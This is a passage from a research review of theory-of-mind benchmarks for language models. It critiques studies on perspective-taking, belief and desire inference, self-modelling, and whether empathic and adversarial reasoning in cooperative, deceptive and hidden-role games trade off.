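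| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, after a question about what he sees | Distance from typical adults on triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1.35 |
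| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 3.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1.48 |

Zhang and colleagues summarised the director task by the gap between the first two scores and found a rank correlation of −.19 between that gap and the distance on the triangles. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.8 to .6.

The gap between the two scores is also a poor measure here. Seven models scored zero on the second question, so their gap equals their score on the first, and a model that is better at identifying what the director sees looks worse. By this measure, Kimi, with 5 scenes correct, ranks above Flash, with 10.

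Other columns suggest the opposite relationship. Models that did better on what the director sees tended to do better on the triangles, with a rank correlation of about .31, calculated from the published scores. The correlation between the prompted move and the triangles is about .50. Neither is reliably different from zero, because with nine models a correlation must reach about .70 to be significant.

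Zhang and colleagues also report that for eight of the nine models, the human group with the most similar results differs between the two tasks. On the director task, the gap is about 44 percentage points for typical adults and 34 for autistic adults. Because the comparison is only relative, any model with a gap above 39 counts as closer to typical adults, even Flash with 83. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no errors and counts as closer to autistic adults, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is an artefact. When they added children and teenagers, six models were closest to one of those younger groups.

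Gemini 3.0 Pro beat Flash by 12 scenes to 0 on the unprompted move, but their triangle scores were close and rest on only four clips. These results are therefore not a double dissociation, which would need one model to be clearly better on the director task and another on the triangles.

The closest result to a double dissociation is that Sonnet beat Opus on the prompted move, by 10 scenes to 2, while Opus did much better on the triangles. With nine models and several measures to compare, such a pair could easily appear by chance, and Sonnet's lead shrank to 5 scenes against 1 with a fourth block. Testing the same two models on new scenes and clips would show whether the reversal is real.

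### Inferring intentions without taking perspectives

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, made a similar comparison with 37 earlier models. Their intention test has 100 images, many of ambiguous everyday situations. Their perspective test has 241 questions based on Jean Piaget's three mountains task, in which a child picks the photograph that shows how a model landscape looks to someone sitting elsewhere. Gao and colleagues replaced the mountains with cans and the other person with a doll.

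The perspective test requires level-2 perspective-taking, which means working out how the same thing looks from another position. Level-1 perspective-taking only requires knowing that different people can see different things.

Every model scored above chance on intentions, but none did on perspectives. Larger models tended to do better on intentions but not on perspectives. The correlation between the two scores was .03.

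The difference in average scores is weak evidence for separate abilities, because every model did worse on the same test. The correlation is more relevant, but scores below chance make it hard to interpret. A model that always chose its own view would score 0%, while one that guessed at random would score about 29%, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean less ability. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy on intentions but did worse than most of the models on perspectives.

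Gao and colleagues argue that scores this low show egocentrism, not poor vision, because a model that could not make out the pictures would score close to chance. But a model that consistently confused left with right could also score below chance, as it could on CogToM's perception questions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their two tests are poorly matched, since everyday scenes are probably more common in training data than cans arranged around a doll.

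A later benchmark called Omni-Perspective reduces that mismatch by building questions at five levels from each real-world image. *Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* reports results for 61 models on more than 2,200 questions. The models followed the order expected from human theory of mind, except on level-2 perspective-taking.

Using the same image for several questions makes unfamiliar pictures a less likely explanation for the weakness. Poor spatial reasoning could still explain it, because level-2 questions require a model to imagine a scene from another angle. A control question could ask how the objects would look if the table were turned halfway round, with nobody sitting opposite. A model that failed both versions would have a spatial problem, which an aggregate score would count as poor theory of mind.

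### Predictions and inferences from one causal model

Someone who understands how beliefs and desires cause actions should be able to predict what a person will do from their beliefs and desires, and to infer their beliefs and desires from what they do. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers in the two directions were consistent with each other, regardless of whether they matched human answers.

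In the first setting used by Muchovej and colleagues, a character is standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of preferences make 243 versions. For each version, the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-4o assigned to him opening the box or the basket.

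GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based program that took account of beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. The other rule-based programs in the comparison each left out at least one of these.

This was an easy test, because always answering "box" would match the full program 85% of the time. The character should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does, which is true for 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and preferences. GPT-4o's answers matched the full program more often than they matched the always-"box" program, so it must have correctly chosen the basket in some cases.

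The second setting is a film festival, where a character chooses between films starting in 5 and 90 minutes, and likes action films, romances or both. Every version of the fruit story has an exact counterpart in this setting. If GPT-4o used one general model of behaviour, its answers should match closely across the two settings.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the fruit and film settings |
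|---|---|
| The character's action | .48 |
| His beliefs | .78 |
| His desires | .18 |
| His beliefs and desires together | .39 |

Beliefs look much more stable than desires here, but this may not mean that models are better at attributing beliefs. The prompts also state what the containers hold and which films are showing, so a model that assumed the character's beliefs were true would give matching answers in both settings without inferring anything from his behaviour.

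The questions may also have differed in meaning. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the project, includes one question about which container John "would" take fruit from and another about which screening Alex "should" go to. Good advice for Alex depends on which films are really showing, not on his mistaken beliefs about them. If the 2026 study kept that wording, the difference could explain part of the low correlation for actions.

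The third test checked whether GPT-4o's inferences followed from its own predictions. By Bayes' rule:

**probability of a desire, given the action and beliefs ∝ probability of the action, given that desire and those beliefs × prior probability of the desire**

Suppose John thinks the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, and he walks to the basket. Suppose also that GPT-4o predicted this action with a probability of .9 if he likes only apples, .2 if he likes both fruits and .1 if he likes only oranges. If the three preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he likes only apples is .9 ÷ (.9 + .2 + .1) = .75. A consistent model should give a similar figure when asked directly what he likes.

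GPT-4o's direct answers did not follow this pattern. In the film setting, they correlated with the calculated probabilities at .57 for desires but only .03 for beliefs. In the fruit setting, they did not correlate positively.

In a more lenient test, each inferred mental state was fed back to GPT-4o, which then had to predict the action that the inference was meant to explain. In the film setting, it predicted the correct action 81% to 89% of the time. An inference that ignored the action would lead to the correct prediction only half the time, because every situation appears once with each of the two actions.

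The 2026 paper counts these results as failures because they fall short of 100%, but a perfect score may be impossible. If John thinks both containers hold only apples and still walks to the basket, no preference explains his choice. Under the full rule-based program, a preference can explain the action in only 13 of the 18 combinations of beliefs and actions, or 72%. The low correlations are stronger evidence of inconsistency, though the other five combinations may have lowered them too.

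The experiment shows weaknesses in how GPT-4o transfers predictions to a new setting and infers mental states from actions. A benchmark that used only the fruit predictions would miss these weaknesses, and GPT-4o would appear to have a human-like theory of mind.

Both papers tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they do not show whether newer models have the same weaknesses. Their method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which some models, such as Claude 3.5, did not provide. For such models, a tester could ask each question many times and count the answers.

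### Giving the model a record of events

A model can also fail because it loses track of the story before it reaches the question about someone's mind. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* with a method called PDDL-MIND, which uses the Planning Domain Definition Language to describe what each action requires and what it changes.

A language model translates the story into a starting situation and a list of actions. A program then carries out the actions one by one, ignoring any that are impossible, and records where things are and what each person has seen or heard. Finally, the language model answers the question using this record. For Mara's story, the record would show that she saw the tea in the blue tin and was out when Jon moved it.

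Yi and colleagues tried this on FANToM, MuMA-ToM and MMToM-QA, a benchmark with questions about what one person in a household believes and wants. These are some of the accuracy scores, with step-by-step reasoning in both conditions:

| Questions | GPT-4o, story only | GPT-4o, with record | Claude Sonnet 4.5, story only | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA: beliefs | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
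| MMToM-QA: goals | 43.5 | 85.7 | 51.5 | 89.0 |
| MuMA-ToM: beliefs | 57.8 | 88.7 | 66.7 | 95.6 |
| MuMA-ToM: goals towards another person | 31.1 | 92.0 | 44.4 | 82.2 |
| MuMA-ToM: beliefs about another's goal | 37.0 | 83.3 | 64.0 | 87.5 |

Without the record of events, GPT-4o scores 42 points higher on MMToM-QA's belief questions than on its goal questions, which suggests that it is good at reasoning about beliefs and bad at reasoning about goals. With the record, the gap shrinks to about 5 points. Reporting separate belief and goal scores would therefore have attributed the weakness to goal reasoning, when most of it came from difficulty following the events.

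The translation helped GPT-4o more than the program's checks did. GPT-4o's overall score on MMToM-QA was 61.4% from the story alone, 77.4% with a structured list of events, and 88.3% with the full record. On MuMA-ToM, it scored 41.8%, 79.6% and 88.8%. People scored 82.5% on MMToM-QA and 93.5% on MuMA-ToM.

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test parsing and keeping track of events, not reasoning about beliefs. But the record also lists what each person has seen and heard, and ATOMS includes both percepts and knowledge in theory of mind. In Mara's story, the main difficulty is noticing that she missed the move. A stricter test would record only where the objects are and leave the model to work out who saw what.

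Some failures remained even with an accurate record. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on the two household benchmarks and attributed 13 to errors in the record and 27 to errors in reasoning. In one of the reasoning failures, Karen opens a microwave that contains a bag of chips and closes it again without taking them. GPT-4o answered that she was looking for chips and not for a remote control, although it had just written that leaving them suggested she wanted something else. This example shows a failure of desire reasoning much more clearly than the original benchmark score could.

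The gains may not extend to other kinds of stories. Yi and colleagues wrote the rules for actions to suit these benchmarks, and when GPT-4o generated its own rules instead, its score on MMToM-QA fell to 74.9%.

### Modelling others and oneself

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, used a game to compare how well models track their own knowledge and other people's. The model plays with a teammate against two opponents. It reads a story in which people move objects between containers and enter or leave a room, then learns who will have to say what is in one of the containers. The model can then tell someone what a container holds or ask someone, either of which deducts half a point, or it can pass with no deduction. If the chosen player then answers correctly, that player's team earns a point.

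If the teammate has to answer but missed a change, the model should tell him. If he already has the right belief, the model should pass. If the model has to answer but left the room while others stayed behind, it should ask its teammate, because the contents may have changed.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Some newer ones did as well as people at tracking what others knew, but none did clearly better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. With written reasoning, the best models did very well on every task.

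Two control experiments help to locate the errors that models made without reasoning. The first replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The second kept the story but asked about knowledge or beliefs directly instead of asking for a move. Ackerman ran them on seven and six of the more capable models respectively, with these average scores:

| Task | Standard game | Mental states listed | Direct question |
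|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising one's own ignorance | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Recognising the teammate's ignorance | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Telling the teammate's true beliefs from false ones | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |

The same kind of model that scored 64.3% on the last task almost always named the teammate's false belief when asked. A common mistake in the game was telling the teammate something he already believed. The weakness therefore lies more in deciding when to keep quiet than in identifying a false belief. Listing the mental states brought little consistent improvement for seven weaker models, so many of their errors probably came from choosing the wrong move even when they had the necessary information.

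Models struggled to recognise their own ignorance even when asked directly, which suggests a specific weakness. Ackerman also found that, without reasoning, scores on this task did not correlate with scores on the others. But no model did clearly better than chance on it, so differences between their scores may not reflect differences in ability, and the lack of correlation is hard to interpret.

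The self and teammate tasks also differ in what the story describes, as well as in whose knowledge they test. The story describes the change that an ignorant teammate missed, but it mentions no change when the model's character is ignorant, because the character could not have seen one. The model has to realise that something might have happened anyway. The list of mental states includes the hint that things can happen while the player is out of the room, which may explain why scores rose so much.

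The ten people who played the game did well on both tasks, so the instructions were clear enough for them, though Ackerman recruited them through channels for people interested in AI alignment. The game mainly covers knowledge and belief, so it doesn't show whether models have similar trouble with their own desires or intentions.

In a fairer comparison, the player and the teammate would both leave while the opponents stayed behind, the story would mention no further events, and the question would be whether each of them knows what is in the box. If a model recognised that the teammate might be wrong but not that it might be wrong itself, its problem would be specific to modelling itself. If it missed both, it would be failing to consider events the story does not mention.

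## Empathic and adversarial reasoning compared

If Jon knows that Mara wrongly believes the tea is in the blue tin, he can leave a note there telling her where it went, or he can use her mistake to keep the tea for himself. Both choices rely on the same inference about what Mara believes. The first takes empathic reasoning, which means reading another's feelings and needs in order to respond helpfully, while the second takes adversarial reasoning, which means reading an opponent's beliefs and plans in order to outguess, resist or mislead them.

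Developers might still worry that training a model to be kinder will make it easier to fool, or that training it to be shrewder will make it callous. Whether that worry is justified depends on what they mean by a trade-off between kindness and shrewdness.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

The word can mean that the two skills compete, so that a gain in one costs something in the other. People also use it more loosely when the skills are merely independent, so that a model good at one may happen to be poor at the other. Or they may have noticed that some models behave kindly and others ruthlessly, which could be a difference in disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice, between models that have both skills. These claims predict different data:

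| Claim | Scores of equally capable models | Effect of training one skill | Effect of telling the model which aim to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skills compete | Models that are better at one are worse at the other | The other skill gets worse | The weaker skill stays weak |
| The skills are independent | One score does not predict the other | The other skill stays the same | The weaker skill stays weak |
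| Models have both skills but differ in disposition | Both scores are good on direct questions, but free choices differ | Choices may change while answers to direct questions do not | Most of the difference in behaviour disappears |

It is also possible that the skills are correlated even among equally capable models, because both require working out what someone believes and wants. Wimmer and Perner's results give some support for this, since children who understood the character's false belief could usually also predict how he would mislead a rival or inform a friend.

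### Whether manipulators read minds unusually well

In 2005 Angelica Ronald and colleagues used the terms "nice" and "nasty" theory of mind in a study of preschool children. The terms are useful because they describe what a child does with an inference. A boy who teases his sister about her fear of the dark and a boy who comforts her have both noticed that she is afraid.

The evidence for the popular idea that manipulators are gifted mind readers is mixed. In its favour, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham reported in 1999 that, among children aged 7 to 10, ringleaders of bullying did better on stories about beliefs and emotions than their followers, their victims and the children who defended victims. Ringleaders also have to manage their followers, so their higher scores may reflect leadership as much as cruelty.

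Research on adults often uses the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical and calculating approach to other people). It also separates cognitive empathy, or working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, or sharing the feeling. In 2012 Michael Wai and Niko Tiliopoulos found that students with stronger dark-triad traits had less affective empathy but little impairment in cognitive empathy. That fits a difference in disposition better than a difference in skill, because these people may understand a victim's distress but be less troubled by it.

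Machiavellianism should show the clearest link with mind-reading skill, but the studies disagree. In 2007, Tünde Paal and Tamás Bereczkei found no correlation between Machiavellianism and scores on mind-reading stories. In 2010, Farah Ali and Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic found that more Machiavellian people did worse on the Eyes test. In 2012, Zsófia Esperger and Bereczkei found that Machiavellian people were more inclined to think about others' mental states unprompted.

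Some disagreement is expected because adult tests of theory of mind correlate so weakly that the result will depend on the test. But the results are also compatible if Machiavellian people think about minds more often without doing it more accurately. Pomareda and colleagues made a similar distinction between the quantity and quality of mindreading. A con artist may need only ordinary insight to see that a lonely person wants company, and most people who see this don't use it to steal.

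### Cooperation and competition in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the largest body of data on how models treat others in strategic settings. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from experimental economics, including auctions, bargaining, trust games and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompts gave the number of rounds and used neutral letters instead of words like "cooperate".

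The models scored fairly similarly in the games that Affonso groups under competition, coordination and strategic depth. On strategic depth, scores ran from 0.54 to 0.90, with a standard deviation equal to 11% of the mean. One of those games requires some adversarial reasoning. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should choose 33, and one who expects them all to reason that way should choose 22.

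Cooperation varied far more. Across ten games, including the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Affonso describes this as a 48-fold difference. The ratio is so large mainly because 1.5% is close to zero, and the 70-percentage-point gap is easier to interpret.

Even the 70-point gap is partly due to the models facing different opponents. The nine leading models played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, and played each game once per strategy. The other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, also played against each other and themselves, so they met several partners that hardly ever cooperated. It is fairer to compare models within each group, where the range is 23.0% to 71.5% for the leading models and 1.5% to 56.8% for the other 16.

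How models responded to the opponent's previous move is more informative than the overall rates:

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed strategies | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | Fixed strategies | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
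| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and fixed strategies | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Models and fixed strategies | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and fixed strategies | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Opus's opponents cooperated in about 72% of the rounds behind these figures, and Haiku's in 50%. If Opus had faced opponents like Haiku's and responded to them as it did to its own, it would have cooperated about 54% of the time, which would cut its lead over Haiku from 32 points to 14. This adjustment is probably too large, because some opponents cooperated only in return for Opus's cooperation. A similar adjustment would barely raise GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate, because it almost never cooperated, even with a partner who had just cooperated.

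These are differences in disposition. No cooperation rate is the correct one, so the rate cannot measure a skill. A low rate also does not show that a model reasons badly about its partner, because defecting in a single round gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. A player who always defects or always cooperates does not need to think about the partner at all.

The final round shows how hard it is to infer skill from such choices. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Opus still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. It may have understood the incentive to defect and chosen not to act on it, or it may not have recognised the incentive. Affonso favours the first explanation because Opus's written reasoning mentions fairness, but concedes he cannot rule out the second. Asking each model which choice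 would earn more in the last round would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another comparison gives more direct evidence about a trade-off between strategic depth and cooperation. Turning on written reasoning raised strategic-depth scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cooperation fell only slightly, from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

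Affonso also reports no link between cooperation and hard bargaining, because models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total in negotiation games however much they cooperated elsewhere. This is his weakest result. He gives no correlation, and the figures come from games between models, which the most cooperative ones did not play. He reports that Anthropic's models, which include the four most cooperative, asked for 32% to 41% in one bargaining game while OpenAI's newest models asked for more, which looks like a link. The size of a demand also doesn't show whether a model can tell when the other side is about to walk away, as a skilled negotiator would.

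The similarity in competitive play calls for the same caution because Affonso records how much models bid in auctions, but not how much they earned. Two models can bid similar amounts even if only one adjusts its bids to its rivals. The study therefore shows large differences in models' willingness to cooperate, but does not establish how well any of them reads a partner or an opponent.

### Helping and misleading in the same game

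A better test of skill would give a model the same situation with opposite aims. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) describes such a game, built for vision-language models. Two characters, a guide and a seeker, share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. Only the guide knows which. The guide should lead the seeker to the reward in the cooperative version and keep the seeker away from it in the competitive version. Over ten rounds both can move, turn and show emotion, and they speak in rounds three, six and nine. After the last round, the box nearest the seeker opens.

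Yan and colleagues also varied whether they instructed the guide to consider the seeker's beliefs. A competitive guide that ignores those beliefs should walk towards the box it likes and give the location away, while one that considers them should bluff. This makes four conditions with 50 trials each. Each score is the share of trials that end as the theory predicts.

None of the 11 vision-language models scored significantly above 50% in any condition. Many tended to choose the same box regardless of where the reward was, and some barely moved. LLaVA-7B scored zero in every condition because trials in which the seeker reaches neither box count as failures. Scores this low cannot show whether helping and misleading compete. The models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger ones might do much better.

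PCM-LLM, which combines a language model with a separate program for reasoning about beliefs, was the only system to succeed in every condition. When instructed to consider the seeker's beliefs, it scored 84% when helping and 70% when misleading. One system can evidently do both, although its designers built that ability in by hand.

One result does look like a trade-off. Yan and colleagues trained two models to imitate PCM-LLM's moves, and both got worse at cooperating. The smaller one got better at misleading, from about 40% to about 70%, but the researchers doubt it learned to deceive, because its signals were no more coherent than before.

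A simpler explanation is that the trained seekers tended to go to the opposite box from the one the guide's movements and gaze pointed to, as another of the study's measures suggests. This tendency alone would produce both changes, because if the guide heads for the reward and the seeker goes the other way, the pair fails when the aim is to help and succeeds when the aim is to mislead.

The game has a deeper problem as a test of trade-offs, because the same model plays both characters. It must send and read signals well to cooperate, and it must fool a copy of itself to mislead. A model that became better at spotting lies would therefore score lower in the competitive condition, even though its adversarial reasoning had improved. Pairing every model with the same partner would remove this problem.

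### The parts of empathic skill

If empathic reasoning is several skills, it is hard to say whether it trades off against anything. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 real conversations between 11 adults and various chatbots, on topics such as friends, money and politics. At each turn, the participants recorded how their mood had shifted, what the chatbot had done, and what they had wanted it to do. They then compared three replies: the original, one the chatbot wrote after learning their preferences, and one they drafted themselves.

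Eleven models then read the conversations turn by turn and tried to predict these judgements. Their rankings depended heavily on the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at naming the participants' emotions when near misses earned partial credit, and Mistral Large was worst. But Mistral Large was best at predicting which kinds of behaviour a participant wanted (82.7%), and Claude Opus 4.7 was worst (76.7%). Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred (64.6%, where guessing would give 50%).

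The composite score, a weighted combination of several of these results, hid nearly all of this. It ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100, with Claude Opus 4.6 first and Grok 4 last. But Opus 4.6 was second from last at predicting the behaviour participants wanted.

The reversal between Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large resembles a double dissociation within empathic reasoning, but it could also reflect how the models respond to writing style. Participants probably often liked the reply they had drafted themselves, so a model could do well on the comparisons by recognising human writing. A model that favours chatbot style would do badly, however well it understood the person. This might be why the rankings of five of the eleven models, including GPT-5.4, had a slightly negative correlation with the participants' rankings on average.

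The evidence also comes from only 11 people. Lubrano and colleagues checked whether the rankings held for each person, and the two Opus models led on the reply comparisons for seven of the 11.

GPT-5.5 was among the best both at predicting preferred replies and at judging whole conversations, while most leading models were good at only one of these. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between the two. One model that does well at both rules out a strict trade-off, but models that are better at one skill could still tend to be somewhat worse at the other. None of the tasks involves an opponent, so the benchmark cannot show how these skills relate to adversarial reasoning.

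### Spotting liars and lying

Hidden-role games show that adversarial reasoning also has parts. In Among Us, impostors sabotage a crew while the crewmates try to identify them and vote them out. Mirakhor (2026) ran more than 8,700 games with 21 model families, and asked the players at fixed points in their meetings what they believed. He used the answers to calculate eight measures of how well the players detected, deceived and influenced each other, and kept to the facts.

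Win-based ratings reflected how well crewmates detected impostors but not how well impostors deceived crewmates. Both skills are adversarial, yet a developer could not tell from a model's rating whether the model lies convincingly.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) makes a slightly different distinction, between reading other players and influencing them, in two forms of Werewolf and in Avalon. The reading task involves identifying who is secretly on which team, and the influence task tests whether a player's messages change how the group votes. Influence need not be hostile, because honest players also have to persuade the others.

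*Beyond Survival* (2025) tested models on social deduction, scoring five dimensions of social ability, their votes and their guesses about roles. About half the models scored below 0.50, with clear gaps in deception and counterfactual reasoning. Newer models seem more capable. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which the evil players know who their teammates are and hide their leader from the good players, who don't know theirs. He describes elaborate joint bluffs by the evil players and successful group detective work by the good ones, but also weak long-term planning.

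Winning social deduction games such as Werewolf may take less mind reading than it seems. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) notes that with only two sides, every clue points to a single hidden team. A model that has learned what suspicious talk sounds like can do well without considering what any player wants. The paper therefore adds a Jester, a role that in most versions of the game wins by getting voted out. A player who sounds guilty may now be a werewolf or a Jester hoping to be accused, and telling them apart requires thinking about what each wants.

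These games also involve cooperation. Every player has teammates, and the good side can win only by sharing information with people it has reason to trust. A win rate therefore reflects both cooperation and deception, so it would be a poor measure of one side of a trade-off between empathic and adversarial reasoning.

### White lies and polite speech

Telling a white lie requires both empathic and adversarial reasoning. Suppose Mara has knitted Jon a scarf that he finds hideous, and he tells her that he loves it. He has to recognise that the truth would hurt her, which is empathic. He also has to predict what she will believe after hearing him, and avoid giving himself away, for example by never wearing the scarf. This planning is adversarial, like bluffing at cards, even though Mara is not his opponent.

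*TactfulToM*, a benchmark by Liu, Pretty and colleagues, tests whether a model understands white lies and the kind motives behind them, such as sparing someone's feelings. Language models produced its everyday conversations by expanding hand-written stories, with people helping at several stages.

A model can recognize a lie but misread the motive, or the reverse. It might correctly answer that Jon dislikes the scarf but explain his remark as selfish flattery, or it might correctly explain the remark as kindness but answer that he likes the scarf. A matched story could keep the false compliment and change only the motive, so that Jon praises the scarf because he wants to borrow money. The belief questions would have the same answers in both stories, and only the answer to why he praised the scarf would change. A model that answered the belief questions correctly in both stories but the motive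 question correctly in only one would have a specific problem with either kind or selfish motives.

Choosing what to say involves a different sort of trade-off, between honesty and kindness. A model of polite speech that Erica Yoon and colleagues published in 2020 treats a speaker as weighing several goals. In simplified form:

**value of a remark = a × how well it informs the listener + b × how good it makes the listener feel + c × how honest and kind it makes the speaker look**

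Suppose that remarks are scored from 0 to 10 for information and for feelings, ignoring appearances. "It's terrible" scores 10 for information and 0 for feelings, "it's wonderful" scores 0 and 10, and "it's not my favourite" scores 6 and 5. A speaker who gives information and feelings a weight of 0.5 each should choose "it's not my favourite", which scores 5.5 against 5 for each of the others. A speaker who gives information a weight of 0.8 should say "it's terrible", which then scores 8. Both speakers understand the listener equally well and differ only in their weights.

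In 2025 Sonia Murthy and colleagues used this approach to estimate how much weight language models give to informing people and to sparing their feelings. By default, reasoning models gave more weight to informing, and the balance shifted as expected when prompts told the models to put one goal first. In open models that the researchers followed through training, the largest shifts came early. The starting model and the text it had learned from had more lasting effects than the feedback data or the training method.

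These weights describe what models tend to say, and the response to prompts suggests that models could produce either kind of remark. Training that makes a model blunter does not necessarily make it worse at predicting what will hurt someone. A model might say "it's terrible" after correctly predicting that Mara will be upset, or without predicting her reaction at all, and the remark alone does not show which. Asking the model separately how she will feel would distinguish the two cases.

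### What a trade-off in skill would look like

None of these studies measured empathic and adversarial skill in the same models with questions matched for difficulty, though some have suitable material. *SoMi-ToM* (2025) includes 20 tasks in which three agents cooperate and 15 in which one of them covertly obstructs the others, so the same model can answer questions about both. *MindGames* (2026) puts cooperative, competitive, mixed-motive and deception games on one platform. But a cooperative game may be easier than a deceptive one, in which case a gap between scores would be weak evidence of a difference in skill.

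Matched questions could use one story for both aims. In Mara's story, the model would have to choose what Jon should say, either to help her find the tea or to stop her finding it. Keeping the facts, length and options the same solves the problem of difficulty, but both questions then depend on nearly the same inference about her belief, so a trade-off between the two skills would have little effect on the answers. Questions that test what is distinctive about each skill, such as comforting someone or anticipating a rival's bluff, are harder to match and would need adjusting against a reference group.

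Even with good questions, the obvious correlation across models can mislead. Suppose that a model's empathic score depends on G + T and its adversarial score on G − T, where G is general ability and T is a shift that helps one skill exactly as much as it harms the other. This is a trade-off by construction. If G and T are unrelated, and measurement error is negligible, then:

**correlation between the two scores = (variance of G − variance of T) ÷ (variance of G + variance of T)**

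If general ability (G) has a standard deviation of 20 points across models and the trade-off (T) has one of 5, the correlation between the two skills is (400 − 25) ÷ (400 + 25) = .88. The skills appear to go together despite the trade-off because strong models beat weak ones at both. Among closely matched models, where G has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to −.47. A positive correlation in a sample that mixes old and new models is therefore no evidence against a trade-off.

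A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake by comparing only models with the same average of the two scores, as models A and B had on their three axes. Any model that is higher on one score must then be lower on the other, so the correlation will be −1 even if the skills are unrelated. To avoid this, the researcher has to measure general ability with other tests, such as mathematics or the control questions.

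Training one skill and measuring the effect on the other would give stronger evidence. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three games that involve hidden roles and teamwork. Its win rate against a much larger opponent rose from 33% to 81% on those games and from 39% to 54% on three others it had not trained on. Prompting alone added only about 6 points. Since the gains carried over to new games, the model probably learned something more general than the rules, though these games reward coordination as well as suspicion.

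A researcher could test empathic reasoning in a game-trained model and in a copy given the same amount of training on mathematics instead. The copy is needed because any narrow training can weaken a model elsewhere. If the game-trained model scored 74% on 1,000 empathy questions and the copy scored 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, so the 6-point gap would be unlikely to come from the choice of questions. Repeating the training several times would show whether the gap came from one unlucky run. The reverse experiment would train a model to comfort people and then test whether opponents could fool it more easily. If each kind of training weakened the other skill, and mathematics training did not, that would be good evidence that the skills compete.

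The questions would also have to keep disposition out of the scores. A model trained to be honest may refuse to write a misleading message, and if a test counts the refusal as a failure, the model will score poorly on adversarial reasoning even though it might correctly identify which of four messages would fool a rival. A model trained on competitive games might reply coldly to someone in distress but answer correctly when asked what that person needed. If a model showed no loss on direct questions like these, the training would have changed what it tends to do but left both skills intact.

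## Whether test scores predict behaviour in use

People who compare models on a benchmark usually want to know how the models will behave in use. A household assistant that understands what Mara believes should tell her, without being asked, that the tea is now in the red tin. A score is useful if it helps predict behaviour like this.

Separate scores for belief, desire and intention have to predict behaviour better than the aggregate score does. Suppose that, across many models, the aggregate, a plain average of these scores, correlates at .60 with how often an assistant warns people about changes they missed. A belief score that correlates at .80 would be a better basis for choosing an assistant for that job, but if it also correlates at .60, the average would serve just as well.

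### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

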